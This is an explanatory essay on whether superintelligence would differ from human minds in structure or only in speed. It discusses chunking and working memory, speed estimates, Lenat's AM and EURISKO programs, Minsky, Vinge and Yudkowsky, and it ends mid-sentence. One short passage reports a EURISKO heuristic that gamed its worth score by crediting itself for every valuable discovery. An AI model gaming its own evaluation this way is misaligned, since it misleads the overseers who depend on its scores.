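# How superintelligence might differ from human intelligence in structure, not only in speed

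## What speed alone would change, and what counts as a structural difference

Superintelligence means a system, so far hypothetical, that far exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to running a company. People who expect such a system disagree about whether it would think the way humans do, only much faster, or would also hold, form and combine ideas that no human could, even with unlimited time. People could in principle follow the reasoning of a system that was only faster by taking longer over it, but they might not be able to follow reasoning that used such ideas.

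The statistician Irving John Good gave the first well-known definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He described a machine that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected the machine to design better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

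*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, has since set a higher standard by comparing a superintelligence with whole research fields. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend 10 years on a single problem, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper limits the experts to 2010 technology, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem. A program such as AlphaGo, which surpassed humans only at the board game Go, does not qualify.

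Both definitions concern results, so a system could meet either one by doing ordinary human thinking at enormous speed or by thinking in some way that humans do not. Telling the two apart takes a few concepts from psychology and computing, most of which can be illustrated with a bakery.

### Abstraction, chunks and working memory

Abstraction means leaving out detail to handle something complicated as a single thing. To a chemist, an egg is a mixture of proteins that set when heated. To a baker, it is an ingredient in batter. The customer thinks about a cake, and the shop's owner thinks about orders, prices and the local market for cakes. Each of these is an abstraction layer, a level of description with its own concepts. The baker can work well with batter without knowing anything about proteins. Computers have layers too, with transistors at the bottom, then instructions, then programs.

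According to Good, minds use such layers to reduce what they must store and process. A listener remembers a word but forgets its exact sound, and the same kind of saving occurs with sentences and meanings. Recognition at one layer can also help at another, since a listener may identify an unclear sound only after recognising the word around it.

Within one person's memory, the corresponding unit is the chunk, a group of items remembered as one. Boing Boing's *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) gives the example of a baker who thinks "add all the eggs" rather than thinking about breaking each egg in turn. Chunks can contain other chunks. Adding the eggs is part of making the batter, which is part of baking the cake. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) gives the example of paragraphs, which contain phrases, then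 words, then letters, and finally pen strokes.

People need chunks because working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is small. The psychologist George Miller put its size at about seven items in 1956, and later researchers have tended to say four. The limit may be even lower. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, a 2026 paper, describes experiments in which people recalled about three chunks when they could not silently rehearse. Psychologists also disagree about what kind of limit this is. Some posit a fixed number of slots, while others, as *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* explains, posit a shared resource that leaves less for each item as more are added.

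How much a chunk can carry is another matter. Inyushin (2026), in *Representational recoding and capacity limits*, goes back to a demonstration that Sidney Smith gave in 1954. Smith taught people to replace pairs of binary digits with single symbols: 00 became 0, 01 became 1, 10 became 2 and 11 became 3. The eight digits 00011011 then shrink to 0123, with nothing lost. Smith also used larger groups, and after long practice could recall about forty binary digits without error. Inyushin expresses the principle as

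C ∝ K × I

where C is effective capacity, K the number of chunks a person can keep active and I the average information in each. Training raised I and left K where it was.

Chunking, however, can hide how a quantity depends on its parts. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. A driver can read speed off a dial as one quantity, but the dial alone does not show how speed would change with distance or with time. A baker who knows that the oven "runs hot" has only one thing to remember, but cannot tell from it whether the thermostat or the fan is at fault.

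That drawback matters most when a problem depends on several relations at once. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested the human limit on such problems by asking 30 academics and graduate students to match verbal descriptions to bar graphs of invented data. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. The size of that difference might depend on a third variable, such as icing, and the effect of icing might depend on a fourth. The researchers chose such interactions because a person cannot easily split them into smaller problems. Participants were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and one said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" (University of Queensland, 2005). On five-way interactions,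 participants did no better than chance.

The difficulty may lie more in remembering how items are linked than in remembering the items themselves. In experiments reported in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019), people made more errors when they had to remember longer word lists, but they mostly gave another word from the same list and very rarely one from outside it. They still remembered the words but had lost track of which belonged where. In the same way, a baker can remember six ingredients and six quantities but mix up which quantity goes with which ingredient.

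### The speed case in numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would threaten human survival, suggest that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people. They explain the figure in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement. A transistor, the basic switch in a computer chip, can switch billions of times a second. Even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. With one billion as the round figure for transistors, the ratio is

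10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10⁷, or ten million.

One switch of a transistor does much less than one spike of a neuron, so Yudkowsky and Soares allow a thousand switches for each spike. This reduces their estimate of the transistor's speed advantage from a factor of ten million to 10,000.

The thousand switches happen in series. The calculation leaves out work that can be done in parallel, since extra circuits can handle it. It covers the information that a spike carries but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, although Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that needed well over a thousand serial steps. The figure also depends on someone knowing which computations to run and having hardware that can run them at close to transistor speed. They offer it as an illustration of what physics permits.

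Present AI systems run far below that limit. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online essay, estimates the speed of a language model on Nvidia's A100, which newer chips have since replaced. An efficient matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes about 100 microseconds on it. A model with 100 layers needs at least two of these per layer, one after another, so each token (a word or piece of a word) takes about 20 milliseconds. That allows 50 tokens a second, or about 20 words, compared with perhaps one word a second for a fast typist. One reply to the essay proposed a separate multiplier for every connection in the network, which might run a million times faster than a brain but would need roughly 300,000 times more silicon. The essay's author doubted that signals could cross so large a machine quickly enough. The essay's timing estimate is a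 good argument against treating a chip's clock speed as its speed of thought, but it leaves open what purpose-built hardware could do, so the 10,000-fold figure is best taken as a thought experiment.

A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would fit 10,000 years of thought into one calendar year and about 27 years into a day. Waiting 40 minutes for a cake to bake would feel like waiting about nine months. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describing such a mind. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and it would watch a dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for several hours. (A fall of one metre would in fact seem to last about 75 minutes.) Bostrom calls this speed superintelligence and distinguishes it from collective and quality superintelligence.

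Such a mind could master subjects no human has time for. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes hypothetical AI systems that spend the equivalent of a million years learning a branch of mathematics only five years old. A single mind at 10,000 times human speed would need a century to do this, so the example requires greater speed or many copies working in parallel.

The cake, meanwhile, is still in the oven. Suppose a baker spends ten hours on a new recipe, nine of them thinking and one waiting for a test cake. Speed up the thinking 10,000 times and the nine hours shrink to about three seconds. The job now takes one hour and three seconds, which makes it about ten times faster overall. Engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work cannot go faster and the rest goes k times faster, the total speed-up is

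1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

and however large k becomes, the result never exceeds 1 ÷ s.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this law to science. If about 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each building on the one before, then AI could speed up the whole about tenfold and fit a century of biology into a decade. This assumes that more AI agents cannot shorten the chain of insights. That is reasonable for extra agents, but a faster thinker would reach each insight sooner. For a speed superintelligence, the part that could not be sped up would be the experiments. Genewein and colleagues point out that weather, living things and economies run in real time unless a simulation is precise enough to replace them, and that building anything takes time and energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also counts physical experiments and capital among the things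 that would slow progress, but still finds a century of technological progress in a decade more likely than not.

Speed should help more in mathematics, which doesn't have to wait for physical processes such as baking. But in some problems, the number of possibilities grows so quickly that even a large increase in speed helps little. A baker with 20 optional ingredients has about a million possible combinations, and each further ingredient doubles the number. A mind that checks every combination at 10,000 times the speed can handle only 13 more ingredients in the same time. Good methods often avoid checking every combination, but finding such a method is different from running an exhaustive search faster.

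In 1965, Good expected computers to have roughly a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse speed. But the brain has billions of neurons working simultaneously, so he thought it "fairly probable" that an ultraintelligent machine would also have to be "ultraparallel". He was not certain, because the brain may use much of its parallel work to compensate for unreliable neurons.

### What remains at equal speed

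We can remove speed from the comparison by imagining the machine slowed until its basic steps take as long as a person's, giving both the same amount of time, and asking what the machine can still do that the person cannot. A structural difference is a difference in what a mind can represent, hold in mind at once or combine that remains after this adjustment.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human cognition, partly supports the test. It treats processing speed separately from the cognitive faculties, partly because speed also depends on hardware and networks. It also notes that a system with a better strategy will solve a problem sooner. The test should therefore equalise the time each step takes, but not the number of steps. A baker who finishes early because her hands move faster would lose her advantage under this test, but she would keep it if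 she finished early because she saw that two recipes can share an oven.

The difference that remains after accounting for speed might simply be more capacity of the same kind. A machine could hold twelve interacting facts about a cake in mind, while a person can hold four, and otherwise reason just as the person does. Genewein and colleagues list working memory separately from processing speed among the advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power.

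The machine's thinking might also be organised differently. Digital systems can copy their memories exactly and pool what many copies have learned. Their layers of abstraction could differ as well. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that humans form rich abstractions because they can communicate so little of what they think. A machine that exchanges information freely may not need coarse concepts like "cake batter". It may form finer ones or never learn to abstract well at all, so a different organisation could turn out to be worse. Models that learn from human data do seem able to reason with human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this answers Lawrence's argument.

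The most radical structural difference would be concepts that humans cannot form. These are very hard to demonstrate because any concept people can understand doesn't qualify, so the evidence would have to be indirect. For example, a machine might predict exactly how every cake will turn out using an internal quantity that nobody can restate in terms of heat, moisture and time. Even that would be inconclusive, because people might only need more time to understand the quantity.

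### When more capacity becomes a new ability

The line between more capacity and a new kind of thinking is not always clear. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an animal must remember at least four items to recognise the pattern ABAB. An animal that can remember only three will miss the pattern altogether, and running its brain faster would not let it remember a fourth.

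The example comes from Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They argue that a general increase in the capacity to process information produced everything distinctive about human thought, without any special faculty for language or social reasoning. Their evidence includes a puzzle-box experiment in which some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one- or two-stage solutions from others, but only human children, aged three to four, learned the three-stage solution. Other researchers propose special adaptations, and the puzzle-box results alone don't establish which view is right. Cantlon and Piantadosi also define capacity as information per unit of time, which makes it partly a measure of speed and complicates the equal-speed test. The ABAB example avoids this problem because it depends on how many items an animal can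 hold in memory.

Children pass through similar thresholds as they grow. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things at a time, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. Suppose chocolate cake sells better than carrot, and carrot better than lemon. To conclude that chocolate outsells lemon, a child has to relate all three cakes at once. A child who can relate only two may know both facts and still be unable to combine them.

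Adults get around their own limit by grouping items into chunks, writing things down and splitting problems into parts. Defenders of universality hold that with enough time and memory, these methods bring any explanation within human reach. Paper alone does not seem to be enough, since Halford's participants had the graphs in front of them and still could only guess at the five-way interactions. But they were reading the graphs by eye, and a statistician with the same data could calculate a five-way interaction correctly, one step at a time. It is much harder to say whether the statistician would understand the result or would only have computed it.

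## A program that looked for mathematics from simple concepts, 1976 to 1985

To have ideas that no human has, a machine would first need a way to form new concepts. In his thesis, *AM*, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1976) described an early attempt to build such a machine for mathematics. The program, also called AM, started from simple concepts about sets, defined new ones, looked for patterns in examples and calculated which of its many possible next steps seemed most promising. It did not prove theorems, whereas most mathematical programs of the time tried to prove theorems that people had chosen.

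### How AM worked

Lenat started AM with 115 concepts, chosen as ones that a four-year-old might have. They included sets and lists, operations such as joining two sets, and the test of whether two things are equal. Another was the bag, a collection in which order does not matter but repeats do. Three eggs and a lemon make a different bag from one egg and a lemon, but the same set. AM had no concept of number or of proof.

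AM stored each concept in a frame, a form with about 25 slots. One slot held the concept's definition, another held examples, and others held more general or more specialised versions. A slot called Worth held a number from 0 to 1,000. Most slots were blank at the start, and AM worked by filling them in. This often produced new concepts, each with its own mostly blank frame.

At any moment AM had thousands of slots it could work on, so it kept an agenda of tasks ranked by priority and took the one at the top. The tasks came from about 250 heuristics, if-then rules of thumb that Lenat had written. One heuristic, for instance, proposed looking for a more general version of a concept that had very few examples. Others defined new concepts or searched for examples. A heuristic that proposed a task also had to supply a reason for it and a rating for that reason.

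AM calculated the priority of a task as

R × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

where A, F and C are the worths of the action, the slot and the concept, and R combines the reasons. To get R, AM squared the ratings of the reasons, added them up, took the square root and divided by 1,000, with a maximum of 1. Lenat's example is the task of checking examples of prime numbers, with four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. These give an R of 0.648. The action has a worth of 100, the slot 700 and the concept 800, so the bracket comes to 630 and the priority to 408. The priority also set AM's budget for the task, in this case about 41 seconds of computing.

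AM used these scores to measure how interesting something was. A concept's worth rose when AM reached it by more than one route or found an unexpected pattern in it. Otherwise, its worth slowly declined.

### From sets to primes

In the run that Lenat lists task by task, AM reached numbers at task 44, starting from equality. It looked for pairs of things that were equal and found hardly any (2 pairs out of 244 in a test on random lists), so a heuristic led it to loosen the definition. The result was "same size", which treats three eggs and three cups as alike.

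AM then used Canonize, one of its starting concepts. This operation takes a strict test and a looser one, and looks for a standard form such that two things pass the looser test exactly when their standard forms pass the strict one. When the strict test is "equal" and the looser one is "same size", the standard form replaces every item with the symbol T, so three eggs and three cups both become TTT. These collections of T's work as whole numbers, and the user renamed them "Numbers".

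AM built arithmetic from operations it already had. Joining TT and TTT gives TTTTT, which is addition. Replacing each mark in TT with a copy of TTT, and joining the copies, gives six marks, which is multiplication. AM found that the grouping made no difference when it multiplied three numbers, so it redefined multiplication to take a whole bag of numbers at once. It then ran multiplication backwards to find, for any number, every bag of numbers above 1 that multiply to it. For 18 the bags are (18), (2 9), (3 6) and (2 3 3). The numbers in these bags, together with 1, are the divisors of 18 (1, 2, 3, 6, 9 and 18).

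AM got from divisors to primes by using a heuristic about extreme cases. When an operation gives an extreme result for some inputs, such as a very small set, the heuristic makes those inputs into a new concept. AM looked for numbers with very few divisors and found none with zero, only the number 1 with one, and many with two, such as 13. It also found that all its examples of numbers with three divisors, such as 49, were perfect squares, and that their square roots always had two divisors. In one session, AM raised the worth of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600 because of this pattern, and the user named them primes.

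### What AM found and where it stalled

Once it had the concept of primes, AM conjectured that every number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, a result known as the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. It also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM based both conjectures only on examples it had checked.

By Lenat's count, AM defined about 200 new concepts. About 130 were reasonable to explore, and some two dozen of those were significant. The other 60 or 70 were useless. At one point AM kept combining the operation "compose" with itself, producing longer and longer operations that had no use.

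AM found no new mathematics entirely by itself. It came closest with numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12. Lenat thought they were a distraction from primes, but AM's scores kept them on the agenda, and Lenat eventually developed a small theory of them by hand. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had already defined the same numbers in 1915.

AM never came close to discovering fractions. It defined powers but found nothing interesting about them, and its work got worse the further it moved from its starting concepts. A run took about an hour of computing and ended when memory ran out, but Lenat attributed the stall mainly to a lack of new heuristics. AM could define numbers but could not write good rules for investigating them, so it relied on rules about objects in general. Lenat described heuristics as little more than "compiled hindsight", since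 people tend to learn which methods work in a field only after working in it. A faster computer would have completed the tasks on AM's agenda sooner, but it would not have given AM better rules.

### How much knowledge was in the starting point

AM impressed many people, but it was hard to tell why it had worked. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". They used AM as an example of a wider problem, arguing that much AI research consisted of building large and impressive programs without always stating the theory behind them.

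The thesis partly supports the complaint. It presents the heuristics as separate rules, but Lenat acknowledges that the code often combined them into large pieces of program, which made it hard to record what each one contributed. The run he lists task by task was also better than average. Lenat conceded some sloppiness when he replied to the criticism. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, wrote on the discussion network Usenet that AM's behaviour was a success but that the project was a "methodological failure", because researchers had not followed up to find out what caused AM's successes and failures.

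Lenat and John Seely Brown offered an explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). AM's definitions were short programs in Lisp, a programming language whose basic operations are close to those of mathematics, so small changes to a mathematical definition had a good chance of producing another sensible one. For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then repeating the test on the rest. If the comparison is removed, the program checks only whether the lists are the same size, and if the repetition is removed, it checks only whether their first items match. AM produced both of these concepts.

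On this account, some of the credit belongs to the people who designed Lisp and to the mathematicians whose notation they borrowed. The starting concepts also contained human knowledge. One of them, Canonize, turned "same size" into numbers in a single step, and AM used it for nothing else in the run that Lenat lists. The user also supplied better methods for finding square roots and divisors when AM's own proved too slow.

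AM's discoveries could depend heavily on a single starting concept. When Lenat removed equality from the starting set and ran AM again, it never rediscovered equality or found numbers, and instead produced dull facts about lists and bags. Lenat suspected that a much longer run might make up for a missing concept, but he had not shown this.

In another experiment that counts in AM's favour, Lenat added about twenty concepts from plane geometry, such as lines, angles and triangles, but no new heuristics. AM went on to define congruent and similar triangles. The heuristics therefore seem to have captured some general habits of mathematicians, since a disguised recipe for arithmetic should have been of little use in geometry. That is more impressive than such a recipe, but those habits are still human knowledge.

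### Who decides what is interesting

AM did not need its exact scores to make most of its major discoveries. When Lenat gave every starting concept the same worth of 200, AM made largely the same major discoveries in the same order, though each took about three times as long. Choosing at random among the top 20 tasks also made it about three times slower. It slowed down a hundredfold or more only when Lenat had it choose at random from the whole agenda, including tasks it would normally have dropped.

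AM's direction therefore came mainly from the heuristics, which determined what reached the agenda and why. AM predicted that unique factorisation would be useful and that Goldbach's conjecture would be "cute but useless". These predictions resemble a mathematician's judgement, but they came from a note that a heuristic had attached to the concept of primes. According to the note, conjectures linking primes to multiplication or division were likely to be useful. Goldbach's conjecture is about addition, so the note did not apply to it. Lenat's rules could still lead AM to topics he would not have explored himself, as they did with the numbers that have many divisors.

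With his next program, EURISKO, Lenat tried to let the machine improve the rules as well. In the paper *EURISKO*, he again blamed AM's failure on its inability to discover new heuristics. EURISKO stored each heuristic as a concept with its own slots and scores, so that heuristics could work on other heuristics. But according to Lenat and Brown, the small changes to Lisp code that had worked well on mathematical definitions nearly always produced useless rules when applied to heuristics. EURISKO therefore divided each heuristic into many small parts, so that changing one part was more likely to produce a sensible rule.

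Letting a program revise its own rules also made its scores less trustworthy. One new heuristic in EURISKO quickly reached almost the highest possible worth score. Lenat found that it did so by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable.

Lenat applied EURISKO to several fields besides mathematics, but it did not lead to a new generation of machine mathematicians. *Discovery Systems*, a later paper on such programs, says that AM's success had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

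### Would any mind find the same arithmetic?

Lenat did not think his starting concepts, or any others, were the only natural ones. He wrote that visiting aliens might have a different mathematics from ours because their experiences could be very different. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that aliens would at least share our arithmetic. He cited AM as a program that had discovered many principles of arithmetic through an evolutionary search.

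Minsky's argument rests on what he called the sparseness principle, which holds that if two fairly simple processes produce similar things, those things will tend to be identical. Nothing close to a simple, useful idea is nearly as simple. A mind that tries simple ideas before complicated ones should therefore find the same simple, useful ideas as any other mind.

Minsky's evidence came from a search through Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols according to a short list of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the possible machines, starting with the smallest, and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. The rest all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky expected that any machine with a similar but different way of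 counting would be so much more complicated that no brain would come across it first.

He also tried to alter arithmetic by hand. If a number system leaves out 4, then 2 + 2 must be something else, say 5, which makes 5 an even number and forces changes to all the other numbers. After those changes, the numbers have new names but the same properties as before. If instead 139 and 145 are the same number, then their difference, 6, must equal zero, and 4 + 5 becomes 3. Mathematicians have uses for such systems, but they don't work for counting ordinary objects.

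Minsky's explanation for this rigidity was that a few rules can have an enormous number of consequences, but the number of short lists of rules is limited. Most small changes to the consequences therefore give a set that no short list of rules would produce.

AM gives this argument some support. It reached multiplication in four ways, including repeated addition and a method based on pairing the members of two sets. But all four began from concepts that Lenat had chosen, and without the concept of equality AM never reached numbers. Sparseness may make arithmetic hard to avoid in a broad search that starts with the simplest processes, but it does not guarantee that a particular mind, with its own starting concepts and limited time, will find it.

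Counting is also a small part of mathematics. Minds that agree on every fact about whole numbers can still differ over which facts to name. In geometry, AM kept returning to pairs of triangles that share an angle and have parallel sides opposite it. Lenat called the relation "timberline", after the shape of the drawing, and was surprised that it had no common name. He suggested that AM might be using techniques that people do not use in geometry. But "timberline" takes only a sentence to explain, so the example shows that a machine can pick out different concepts from the ones people pick, not that it can form concepts people cannot understand.

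Minsky thought his argument might extend to objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible combinations of features, so a mind that did not group them would never see the same thing twice and could not learn from experience. This is a good reason to expect any mind to use something like human chunks and abstraction layers, but a weaker reason to expect it to use the same ones, since a mind with other senses or a larger working memory might find different groupings more useful.

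Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. He also thought sparseness might apply only to the early stages of a mind's development, while the mind is still concerned with survival and controlling its surroundings. The concerns of aliens far beyond that stage might be unintelligible to us. A superintelligence could therefore share our arithmetic but have very different advanced concepts.

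Minsky's experiment raised the same two questions as AM, about who chose the starting point and what decided which results were interesting. He and Bobrow chose to write their machines in Turing's notation, and they judged that counting was interesting and erasing the input was not. Later programs that started from axioms could do without many of Lenat's concepts and heuristics, but someone still had to choose the axioms, and something still had to decide which of their endless consequences were worth pursuing.

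## Arguments that a greater mind would be organised differently, 1993 to 2014

Minsky accepted that minds far beyond ours might be unintelligible to us, but he did not say what would make them so. Several writers took up that question between 1993 and 2014, basing their arguments on comparisons with animals, the limits of the human brain and the mathematics of decision-making.

### Vinge's dog

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the best-known of these arguments in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for human thinking done very fast, and he believed that most speculation about superintelligence went no further than this. Strong superhumanity, he thought, would take more than "cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind". He found it hard to say what the difference would be,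 so he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

Vinge clearly expected the answer to be no. Written out in steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. A dog's mind would never reach some human insights, however fast it ran.
2. Speed alone therefore cannot take every mind to every insight.
3. Humans stand to some possible minds as dogs stand to humans.
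4. Those minds would have insights that no human could reach just by thinking faster.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, without simply being faster. Two minds can therefore differ in intelligence because of something other than speed, though Hutter adds that we cannot say exactly what makes us more intelligent.

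But nobody has run a dog's mind at high speed, so the claim that it would never reach human insights is an intuition. The thought experiment also leaves the dog without help, and a person who spent a thousand years alone, without language or access to other people's discoveries, might not reach many human insights either. Part of what the dog lacks may be a culture that accumulates knowledge, although dogs have lived among people for thousands of years without picking up much of ours.

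The step from dogs to people is harder to defend, because it assumes that human limits are like a dog's, only higher up. Twirlip of Greymist questioned that assumption in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), part of a mailing-list exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, using three programming languages from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In BlooP, every repetition needs a limit set in advance, as in "knead for ten minutes". FlooP also allows repetition without such a limit, as in "knead until the dough is smooth", and can compute things that no BlooP program can. GlooP would be more powerful still, but as far as anyone knows it cannot exist, because FlooP can already compute everything that is computable. If dogs are like BlooP and people are like FlooP, we cannot infer anything about minds above ours from Vinge's dog. But being able to compute everything in principle does not mean being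 able to understand it, so the comparison with FlooP does not settle the matter either.

Vinge added that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up. His point was therefore about how a mind is organised rather than what a dog's brain is made of. The computer scientist Toby Walsh later used the same example to cast doubt on the idea of an intelligence explosion.

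Vinge also thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. A mind running a million times faster than ours would live through 3,000 years in about a day. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years at that speed. He gave no evidence for either figure, but if he was right, a very fast mind would soon need more capacity.

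Vinge said little about how a strongly superhuman mind would work, but he expected it to consist of many capable parts that could exchange information at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Parts might merge, and the whole might grow or shrink to suit the problem. The number of minds at work on a problem would then be a matter of choice, which it isn't for people.

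### Primitives and structures

Yudkowsky tried to describe the difference more precisely in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He announced it in a post, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), as an attempt to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human".

The essay's definition of smartness, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply to Twirlip (1996), starts from semantic primitives. These are the units that a mind grasps at once, without having to assemble them. Four things then follow from a mind's primitives and what it can do with them:

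- The primitives themselves determine what seems simple in retrospect.
- The ways it can manipulate primitives determine what is obvious to it.
- The ways primitives can fit together determine what it can comprehend.
- The ways it can manipulate the resulting structures determine what it can invent.

An experienced baker sees at a glance that a batter is too wet and needs flour. She can understand a rival's recipe if it consists of steps she knows, but to invent it she would have to find the right arrangement of those steps herself. Yudkowsky compared this gap between understanding and inventing to P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A finished sudoku, for example, is usually much easier to check than to complete.

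On this account, two minds that work at the same speed can still differ in their primitives, the basic elements of their thought, or in what they can build from them. Yudkowsky imagined a mind for which the structures of human thought had become primitives, a change he called a Perceptual Transcend. Such a mind would find everything people can comprehend obvious in retrospect, and everything they can invent obvious outright. It could perceive all human knowledge at once, as a person takes in a picture.

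Someone looking at a picture sees the whole and many of the details together. A mind that held a theory this way could use it as a single unit and still see how its conclusions depended on each assumption. This goes further than chunking, which saves space by hiding the parts, as a speedometer shows speed without showing distance or time.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had thought of the Perceptual Transcend in "maybe thirty seconds", and he left open whether it would lead to new kinds of structure. If it did not, a mind could still build the familiar kinds out of much larger primitives. He accepted that human brains could in principle simulate the new primitives, but he estimated that this would take "billions of years of labor" and considered the possibility practically irrelevant. Though irrelevant to what people could achieve, it matters to the question of structure, because someone who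 spent a billion years carrying out the steps might still not understand the result, like the statistician who can calculate a five-way interaction without seeing what it means.

Another difficulty is that nobody knew how to measure primitives. When a list member complained that his proposed measure of smartness came with no way to measure anything, Yudkowsky (1996) suggested that the SAT, an American college entrance test, measures the ability to trace single causal links, though he did not know why. More usefully, he suggested in the same post that primitives come in several kinds, including visual images, motor skills and causal links. One person may be good at rotating shapes in the mind and another at tracing causes. A machine might therefore have much richer primitives than ours in one area and poorer ones in another, so it may not be possible to rank dogs, people and superintelligences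 on a single scale.

### Five levels, and access to all of them

Yudkowsky developed a much more detailed theory in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). It divides a mind into five levels, each built on the one below:

- **Code**, whose human equivalent is neurons and their circuits.
- **Sensory modalities**, such as sight and hearing.
- **Concepts**, which are reusable patterns that a mind abstracts from experience and stores.
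- **Thoughts**, which are temporary structures of concepts, much as a sentence is a structure of words.
- **Deliberation**, which uses sequences of thoughts to explain, predict, plan and design.

Yudkowsky used addition to show why the lower levels matter. A computer stores the number 13 as the binary digits 00001101 and adds two numbers by applying a few rules to their digits. Researchers who knew nothing about the digits might try to build an adding machine by listing facts such as "two and two make four". To cover every pair of 32-digit binary numbers, they would need 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion. All these facts follow from a short set of rules one level down, but someone who can see only the upper level has to treat each fact as separate.

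Human concepts also have a lower level, but people can barely see it. Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a triangular light bulb. When he tried it, he saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges. He could just make out two conflicts behind this image. The pyramid resolved the first, between a flat triangle and a solid bulb, and the rounded edges then resolved the second, that sharp glass is dangerous. He estimated that the whole process took less than a second, and he could not observe how his mind had detected or resolved either conflict. He offered the example as an illustration, not as evidence for the theory.

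People can think about their thoughts, but they cannot inspect the neurons involved or observe how they form a memory, direct their attention or get from one idea to the next. Yudkowsky argued that a mind built as software could have access to all of these processes and change them deliberately. If it kept making the same mistake, it might trace it from a faulty plan to a badly formed concept, then to the few examples that had produced the concept. A baker who keeps misjudging when a cake is done can only practise more and hope that her judgement improves.

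The levels of a machine mind might also mix in ways that those of a human mind do not. Yudkowsky imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov connecting his brain to a computer and writing search programs that fed directly into his intuitive view of the board. He also suggested that a machine could have a sense for computer code, as people have sight. Human programmers have to reason through code, but a mind with such a sense might notice an error as easily as people notice a crooked picture.

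Yudkowsky argues that evolution left such possibilities unused because it works by small steps, each of which must be useful when it occurs. It cannot easily make two changes that are helpful together but harmful separately. The genetic code, for example, uses 64 three-letter combinations to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning a spare combination to a new amino acid would increase the range of possible proteins, but it would also disrupt existing genes that use that combination. Deliberate thought arrived late, on top of much older systems that evolution has had little time to adapt to it, whereas a designer could plan all of the levels together.

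This is a good argument that the human arrangement is unlikely to be the best possible. It is weaker as a prediction about AI, since it assumes people will design a mind part by part and understand what each part does. The language models of 2026 acquire most of their internal organisation through training, and neither their developers nor the models can read it directly. A mind that recorded and examined every step of its own processing would also have much less capacity left for anything else.

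### Why more combinations are not enough

Looking across levels can also help with problems in the outside world. Suppose a bakery's owner switches to a cheaper egg supplier, and a few weeks later the cakes begin to sink and sales fall. The accounts show lower costs and then lower sales. The baker is still adding six eggs, as the recipe requires, and a chemist who tested one would find nothing wrong with its protein. But the new eggs are smaller, so each cake gets less of the protein that sets in the oven and holds it up. The explanation runs from the egg purchase through the recipe and the chemistry to the fall in sales, and it depends on the weight of an egg, which the chunk "add six eggs" leaves out.

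People can solve this problem by considering one layer at a time, but they first have to suspect the eggs. A mind that held the facts from every layer at once might notice the connection without knowing where to look. In his 1996 post *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky had already treated a larger short-term memory and faster thinking as separate improvements that a redesigned mind might have.

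The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of facts. With n facts there are

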